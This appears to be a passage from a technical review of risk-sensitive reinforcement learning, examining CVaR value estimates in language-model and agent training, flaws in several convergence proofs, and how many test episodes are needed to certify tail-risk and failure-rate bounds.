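A single score for a long answer does not directly show which tokens caused the result. *ShiQ* (2025) notes that bandit methods, which treat the whole answer as one action, cannot use rewards for individual tokens, and it returns to Bellman updates in order to use them. Putting a risk measure inside these updates could bring back the convergence failures described earlier.

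*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic that predicts 200 quantiles of the future reward at every token. The critic bootstraps, because its targets generally include its own quantiles at later tokens. The policy update uses only the average of the resulting estimates, so the policy does not choose tokens by CVaR and the CVaR-greedy cycle does not arise. CVaR appears only in the critic's training loss, which compares the average of the lowest predicted quantiles with the same average in each target.

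That part of the loss does not teach the critic the true CVaR. Each finished answer has one known score, so its tail average is that same score, and this part pulls the lowest quantiles towards the ordinary average, just as applying a nested risk measure to single samples does. Other parts of the loss pull the lowest quantiles back down, so the result depends on the weight of each part. Zhu and colleagues want to dampen low estimates because they attribute many of them to noise, but doing so makes the critic's lower tail unsuitable as a measure of safety. A successor paper, *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the stored quantiles with a flow critic and keeps a similar tail loss.

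One experiment used the 2025 method to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with unreliable answer labels. The model averaged 39.7 per cent over seven tests, compared with 34.7 per cent when trained with PPO. More than half of this gain came from AIME24, which has only 30 problems. In dialogue, training with the method raised the model's score by only half a point. None of these tests measured rare but severe harms.

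Zhu and colleagues also tested a pessimistic critic that took the lowest of several estimates at every token. Training looked stable, but on unfamiliar tasks the model often wrote long, incoherent answers. In dialogue, the model failed to follow the required format, so they could not report a result. Token-level critics can be unreliable even without a risk measure. *TPPO* finds that standard PPO critics fail to track how the expected score changes as an answer develops.

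### Nested risk over tokens

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, start from a risk measure applied at every token. They say they cannot use its Bellman update directly, partly because human preferences give a reward only for the whole answer. Instead, they derive a loss computed from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so their method needs no critic and does not bootstrap.

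The risk in this method is drift from the original model, not harm. At every token, the loss applies a risk measure such as CVaR to the log-ratio between the original and new probabilities of possible next tokens, and sums the results. On AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, the better version of the method had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7 per cent, compared with 53.0 per cent for the best method without the risk measure. The paper also reports less drift, but a model that stays close to an unsafe original can still be unsafe.

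Preferences between whole answers also cannot determine a nested value. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two policies with the same distribution of total reward, and therefore the same human preferences, but different nested CVaRs. In a smaller example, the final score is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and α = 0.75, so the static CVaR is 1. Halfway through, the answer has taken one of two equally likely directions. If one direction leads to 0 or 3 and the other to 1 or 2, the nested CVaR is 1.11. If one leads to 0 or 1 and the other to 2 or 3, it is 1.

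### Agents with rewards along the way

The single-decision argument is weakest for agents that carry out long tasks. A website or another person may respond unpredictably, so the agent's action no longer determines the next state. The agent may also receive rewards before the task ends. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), a language model repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward after each turn. PPO estimates the value of each token using separate discount settings within and between turns. This method has no risk measure. If a developer added one and had the agent choose each turn's action by the CVaR of future reward, the agent could face the stop-or-continue problem, for example when deciding whether to retry a risky command.

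A developer can avoid this by scoring the whole task and applying CVaR to the total. This requires no risk-sensitive critic, but it does require sampling many complete tasks, which may be slow and expensive. Language models have an advantage because their input can include everything that has happened so far. They can adjust their caution to past losses, as the budget method requires, but only if those losses appear in the text and the agent's memory retains them.

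Measuring risk one step at a time can also be misleading. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) scores the risk of each step in an agent's workflow and collects the scores into a curve of tail quantiles. Its method produced lower tail risk than the alternatives with four language models. But if such a curve pools individual steps, it cannot show whether the bad steps occur together. Suppose every task has ten steps, and 1 per cent of all steps have a reward of −1 while the rest have a reward of 0. The CVaR of a whole task's total reward at α = 0.05 is about −1.1 if the bad steps occur independently and −2 if they all fall in the same 1 per cent of tasks, but the curve for individual steps is the same in both cases.

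## What a safety guarantee rests on

Engineers can use a value estimate to steer training, to enforce a limit while the agent trains, or to judge whether a system is safe to run. The consequences of a faulty estimate depend on how they use it.

### Three uses of an estimate

| Use | Estimate never settles | Estimate settles on the wrong policy or objective | Estimate settles too high |
|---|---|---|---|
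| Steering training | The final policy depends on when training stops | The agent misses a better policy | The program favours policies with inflated values |
| Constraint during training | The agent alternates between seeking reward and reducing risk | The limit applies to the wrong quantity | The agent takes more risk than the limit allows |
| Monitor or certificate | The reported figure depends on when training stops | The figure does not measure the risk in question | An unsafe system passes, or an alarm stays silent |

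Steering is the use of a value estimate that tolerates the most error, because nobody has to rely on the estimate being accurate. In the stop-or-continue problem, the CVaR-greedy update leaves the agent with a CVaR of either −10 or about −49, and testing the finished agent shows which.

A constraint is more vulnerable, because training tends to move the agent toward the limit. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward while keeping its estimated CVaR above −10, and the estimate is always 5 too high. More reward usually takes more risk, so the agent will probably end up near the limit, with a true CVaR of about −15. Errors that average zero can also let unsafe policies through. If 100 candidate policies all have a true CVaR of −12 and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, about two policies will appear to meet the limit, and the program will pick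 one of those. If the agent trains in the real world, the harm happens before anyone runs a final test.

People who use a monitor or a certificate rely on the value estimate itself. A monitor might hand control to a human operator whenever the estimated CVaR of the future return falls below −10. In the stop-or-continue problem, training can end with an estimate of −9.75 for an agent that continues for ever, and the monitor would then never hand over control.

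### A contraction without optimality

In *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2023) study agents, such as temperature sensors in different rooms of a building, that share a task but see only their own costs. Each agent keeps a table with a CVaR value for each combination of state, action and risk level, as in Chow and colleagues' method. It updates the table using its own cost and moves it towards its neighbours' tables.

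The optimality proof has three steps. Lemma 1 shows that the update is a contraction. Lemma 2 states that k updates give the best CVaR any policy can achieve over k steps. Theorem 1 combines them to conclude that the updates converge to the best possible CVaR and that the greedy policy achieves it.

Lemma 1 holds because it needs only monotonicity and the effect of adding a constant. The error is in the induction step of Lemma 2, which swaps the order of the agent's and the adversary's choices, as Chow and colleagues' proof does. This swap can change the answer, as in Hau and colleagues' counterexample, where the reported value is 4 and the true value is 0. Without Lemma 2, Theorem 1 shows that the updates converge, but not what they converge to. Chávez and Li (2026) also note in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* that the risk-level equations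 hold only for evaluating a policy.

This operator fixes the next action before the adversary moves, so it gives the correct value of 0 on Hau and colleagues' original counterexample. The counterexample does apply if the agent passes through one more state before making its choice. The adversary then moves before that choice, so the operator gives 4.

Fixing the next action before the state is known causes another error. Suppose the agent reaches state A or B with equal probability. "Left" has a cost of 0 in A and 1 in B, and "right" has a cost of 1 in A and 0 in B. An agent that can see its state can always choose the action with zero cost. The operator has to use the same action in both states, so it gives a cost of 0.5 before discounting, even at α = 1, where CVaR is the plain average.

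The learning algorithm avoids this problem by choosing the action after it observes the next state. But it also chooses the adversary's weight separately for each observed state, so the weights need not average 1. Suppose every step costs 1, γ = 0.7, and two next states are always equally likely. The discounted total is always 3.33, but at α = 0.5 the algorithm settles on about 5.67. This overestimate is cautious, but the contraction proof doesn't cover the update that produces it.

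Al Maruf and colleagues also prove that the agents' tables converge to one another. In their simulation, 40 agents with two states and two actions reached agreement, and the estimated costs rose as α fell. But they did not compare the estimates with the true CVaR of the resulting policy, so their results do not rule out an error that all the agents share.

### A contraction from assumptions CVaR does not meet

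In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) train a simulated robot to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. A network learns quantiles of the task cost, which depends on the robot's progress towards the goal. The training loss includes a penalty based on the CVaR of safety violations, which the program records separately from this cost.

The paper's Theorem 1 states that a risk-sensitive update is a contraction in W₁ with factor γ, assuming that the risk measure and a function Ψ each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most it can magnify a difference. Ψ converts task costs into violation costs, and the paper writes L for its constant.

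So L is not CVaR's constant, and assuming that L is at most 1 isn't enough to show that the update is a contraction. The proof measures distance in W₁, where CVaR's constant is 1/α, rather than by the largest difference in any outcome, where it is 1. The experiments use α = 0.1 and α = 0.05, which give constants of 10 and 20. The factor for the whole update is then γL/α, which must be below 1 for a contraction. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, this requires L to be below about 0.10 at α = 0.1 and about 0.05 at α = 0.05.

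Using W∞ instead would remove the factor 1/α, but Ψ would still be a problem. The paper introduces separate violation costs because the task cost does not capture violations. Two routes can have the same task cost but different numbers of collisions, so no function of the task cost can give the right violation cost for both.

The theorem also describes a different update from the one in the algorithm. The algorithm's targets use the ordinary average of future task costs, and CVaR appears only in the penalty. As written, that penalty depends on stored violation costs, not the network's weights, so its gradient is zero. The two values of α gave identical results in the paper's main table, which is consistent with a zero gradient, although a version that penalised the average violation cost gave different results.

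Proposition 1 claims convergence in finite time because both parts of the loss are convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one. This doesn't follow, for three reasons:

- The quantile loss is convex in the predicted quantiles, but not generally in the weights of a network with hidden layers.
- The targets change with the estimates. Every least-squares fit in the earlier two-state divergence example was convex too.
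- Even with a fixed convex loss, gradient descent may only approach the minimum. If we minimise x²/2 from x = 1 with step sizes ½, ¼, ⅙ and so on, x is about 0.056 after 100 steps and 0.0056 after 10,000, and it never reaches 0.

None of this shows that the robot is unsafe. Over 100 test episodes, the risk-sensitive agent reached 448 goals, compared with 239 for a standard quantile agent. But the average violation cost was 0.05 for both, and the paper does not report the CVaR of either agent's test episodes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of better performance than of lower tail risk.

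### Testing the finished agent

An engineer can avoid relying on the critic by freezing the policy and running it on fresh episodes. The results are valid no matter how the program found the policy, as long as the episodes are independent and resemble deployment. However, this test requires many episodes.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and we want a lower bound on CVaR that assumes nothing else about their distribution. With 95 per cent confidence, the true probability of a return at or below any given level exceeds the share observed in n runs by at most

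√(ln 20 / (2n))

This is the one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For 10,000 runs the margin is 0.0122, so we have to allow for another 1.22 per cent of runs returning 0. At α = 0.05, these could make up 24 per cent of the tail, so the lower bound can be about 0.24 below the CVaR measured in the test. Even if all 10,000 runs return 1, the bound is only 0.76.

Reducing the margin on CVaR to 0.05 takes about 240,000 runs at α = 0.05 and 6 million at α = 0.01. With 10,000 runs at α = 0.01, the bound provides no guarantee, because unseen failures could make up the entire worst 1% of outcomes.

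The bound is loose partly because it holds for every level of return at once. An engineer can get a tighter bound by choosing one level before the test. For example, if the chosen level is 1 and none of 10,000 runs returns less than that, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such returns is below about 3 in 10,000. The CVaR at α = 0.05 is then at least 0.994.

The same reasoning applies to failure rates. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes 29,956 episodes without a failure, or about 47,400 episodes if the test plan allows one failure. At ten minutes each, 30,000 episodes would take one physical robot about seven months, running continuously.

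These figures apply to a single policy chosen before the test. If the engineer tests 20 policies and keeps the best, the bounds have to hold for all 20 at once. A simple correction raises the margin on CVaR from 0.24 to 0.35 and the required number of failure-free episodes from 30,000 to 60,000.

Testing a monitor is harder, because the engineer needs failures to test it on. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses at most a tenth of failures, the engineer needs at least 29 failures, all of them detected. If the agent fails once in 10,000 episodes, collecting that many takes about 290,000 episodes on average. A simulator that produces failures more often would help, if the monitor detects real failures as reliably as simulated ones.

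### Certificates from sampled runs

Two methods from 2026 calculate safety bounds from the agent's runs. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, use such a bound as a constraint during training. The program divides each episode's cost by the safety limit and counts anything above the limit as 1. It then compares the recent costs with a reference distribution that the engineer considers safe:

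bound = risk under the reference + λ × discrepancy from the reference

Here "risk" is the average of a function that rises with cost. The discrepancy includes excess violations, missing zero-cost episodes and differences in how the costs in between are distributed. If the bound is within the risk budget, the next update optimizes reward. Otherwise it only reduces cost.

SteinGate works well as a training method. On one navigation task, 98.7 per cent of its episodes late in training stayed within the cost limit, compared with 25.8 per cent for a standard method that limits the average cost. A method that models extreme costs reached 98.8 per cent, but its return on episodes within the limit was 3.7, compared with 9.8 for SteinGate.

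The bound is weaker as a certificate because the program caps costs at the limit, so a small violation and a catastrophe receive the same cost. The theory also requires the discrepancy itself, but the appendix defines the shape term as a squared discrepancy, so a discrepancy of 0.1 adds only 0.01 before the program multiplies it by λ.

The program has only 16 episodes per update on some tasks and 40 on others. At 95 per cent confidence, the paper's margin for the boundary part of the discrepancy is 0.77 with 16 episodes and 0.49 with 40. If 5 per cent of episodes violate the limit, a batch of 16 contains no violations 44 per cent of the time. When a batch has no violations and its average risk is below the reference, the program replaces the bound with that average, which removes the safety margin even though rare violations may have gone unseen.

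Chemingui and colleagues prove that the next policy stays within the risk budget if the update meets a trust-region condition, which limits how much the policy changes. The condition uses the policy's advantages, the differences in value between actions, so in practice the guarantee again depends on a value estimate. It also requires λ to exceed a quantity divided by a lower bound on the discrepancy. With 16 episodes, that lower bound is probably often zero. When it is zero, no finite λ is large enough if the policy changes.

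Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, consider an attacker who alters what the agent observes. They add random noise to the observations, so a small alteration only slightly changes the probability of each possible observation. They then calculate the lowest entropic value consistent with a probability change of that size. The calculation uses independent runs and a 99 per cent confidence margin, and does not require a converged critic.

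The engineer has to know how large the attack can be, because the bound weakens quickly as the attack grows. In the Lunar Lander test, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, one type of attack can shift up to 68 per cent of the probability between observations with an alteration of 0.1, and up to 95 per cent with an alteration of 0.2.

The proof also assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that this captures long-term effects, because the first alteration influences everything that follows. But a faulty sensor can be slightly wrong at every step. If it is off by 0.01 at each of 400 steps, the errors add up to 4, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.2.

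The certificate covers entropic risk, not CVaR. We can convert it to a lower bound on CVaR by subtracting ln(1/α)/|β|, but at α = 0.05 and β = −0.6 this takes off 5. (The printed pseudocode also applies the exponential at every step instead of once to the total. For two rewards of 0 and β = −1, this gives 0.37 instead of 1.)

Risk-averse training generally led to higher certified bounds than risk-neutral training, even for the average return. In a machine replacement problem, cautious agents repaired the machine earlier, so a small error in the observed wear was less likely to change their decision. Too much caution lowered the bounds because the agents paid for repairs they did not need.

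### When the model is uncertain

An estimate that converges to the correct CVaR for a simulator can still be wrong for the real system. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) applies one risk measure to the randomness within each possible model and another to the uncertainty about which model is right.

Suppose a failure loses 100, and an engineer has two equally plausible models with failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05. At α = 0.05 their CVaRs are −2 and −100. Pooling the models gives a failure probability of 0.0255 and a CVaR of −51. If the engineer instead averages over the worst half of the models, the result is −100. The safety case therefore depends on which model is right.

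Han and colleagues apply both risk measures at every step, so they compute a nested value rather than the static CVaR of the whole run. They prove that the update is a contraction with factor γ. Their bound on the effect of model errors also contains 1/α. With costs between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the bound on the error in the nested value is 4,000 times the total error in the transition probabilities. Even a total error of 0.01 gives a bound of 40, which guarantees nothing because all values lie between −10 and 10. The actual error may be much smaller.

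The extra caution protects against having too little data, and it fades as the program learns more about the training environment. If deployment differs from training, longer training can remove the protection when it is still needed. Han and colleagues suggest stopping early to keep some of it, but the engineer then has to decide when to stop.

Chávez and Li estimate how much data a program needs if it learns the model first and then solves for static risk. They add the cost collected so far to the state, as in the budget method. For S states, A actions, T steps and a target error of ε, the total number of samples grows as follows, apart from logarithmic factors:

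- To evaluate a policy: S · A · T³ · L² / ε²
- To find the best policy: S · A · T⁴ · L² / ε²

L measures how strongly the risk formula magnifies changes in cost. For CVaR it is about 1/α, so α = 0.05 multiplies both counts by about 400 compared with a plain average. Chávez and Li prove the evaluation result for policies whose action probabilities change gradually with past cost, which excludes policies that switch actions abruptly at some budget.

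With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and a target error of 1, the formula for evaluation gives about 160 million samples, ignoring constants. Testing one fixed policy on complete runs takes about 60,000 episodes, or 600,000 steps, for a similar margin, regardless of the number of states. Learning a model makes more sense when the program has to compare many policies or find a new one.

### How far testing can replace a correct critic

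Hau and colleagues argue that the correctness of these methods is critical because people use them for high-stakes decisions. An engineer could reply that a final test prevents the critic's errors from creating a false guarantee. On this view, if the critic is wrong, training produces a worse policy, and the test either rejects it or measures its risk correctly.

The reply is convincing when the critic only steers training and the engineer can run enough realistic episodes. It would deal with most of the failures in the small examples, where the policy's true CVaR is easy to measure. It also means that the lack of convergence proofs need not rule out using neural networks.

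But lost performance can be a safety problem, as it is for the hospital patients in the first section who miss out on a better treatment policy. A test measures only the policies that training produces.

Testing is also a poor substitute when failures are very rare or the system runs very often. A system that passes the test of 30,000 episodes may still fail once in 10,000 runs. At 10 million runs a year, that would be 1,000 failures. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, the test results no longer apply to its current policy.

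A proved lower bound can account for rare, severe losses that testing is likely to miss. Suppose each run has a one in a million chance of losing 1,000,000. This lowers the CVaR at α = 0.05 by about 20, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the loss would not occur in 10,000 test runs. The budget method with rounding down would include the loss if the model contained it with the right probability. If the model omitted it, the calculation would converge just as well, but the bound would be wrong.
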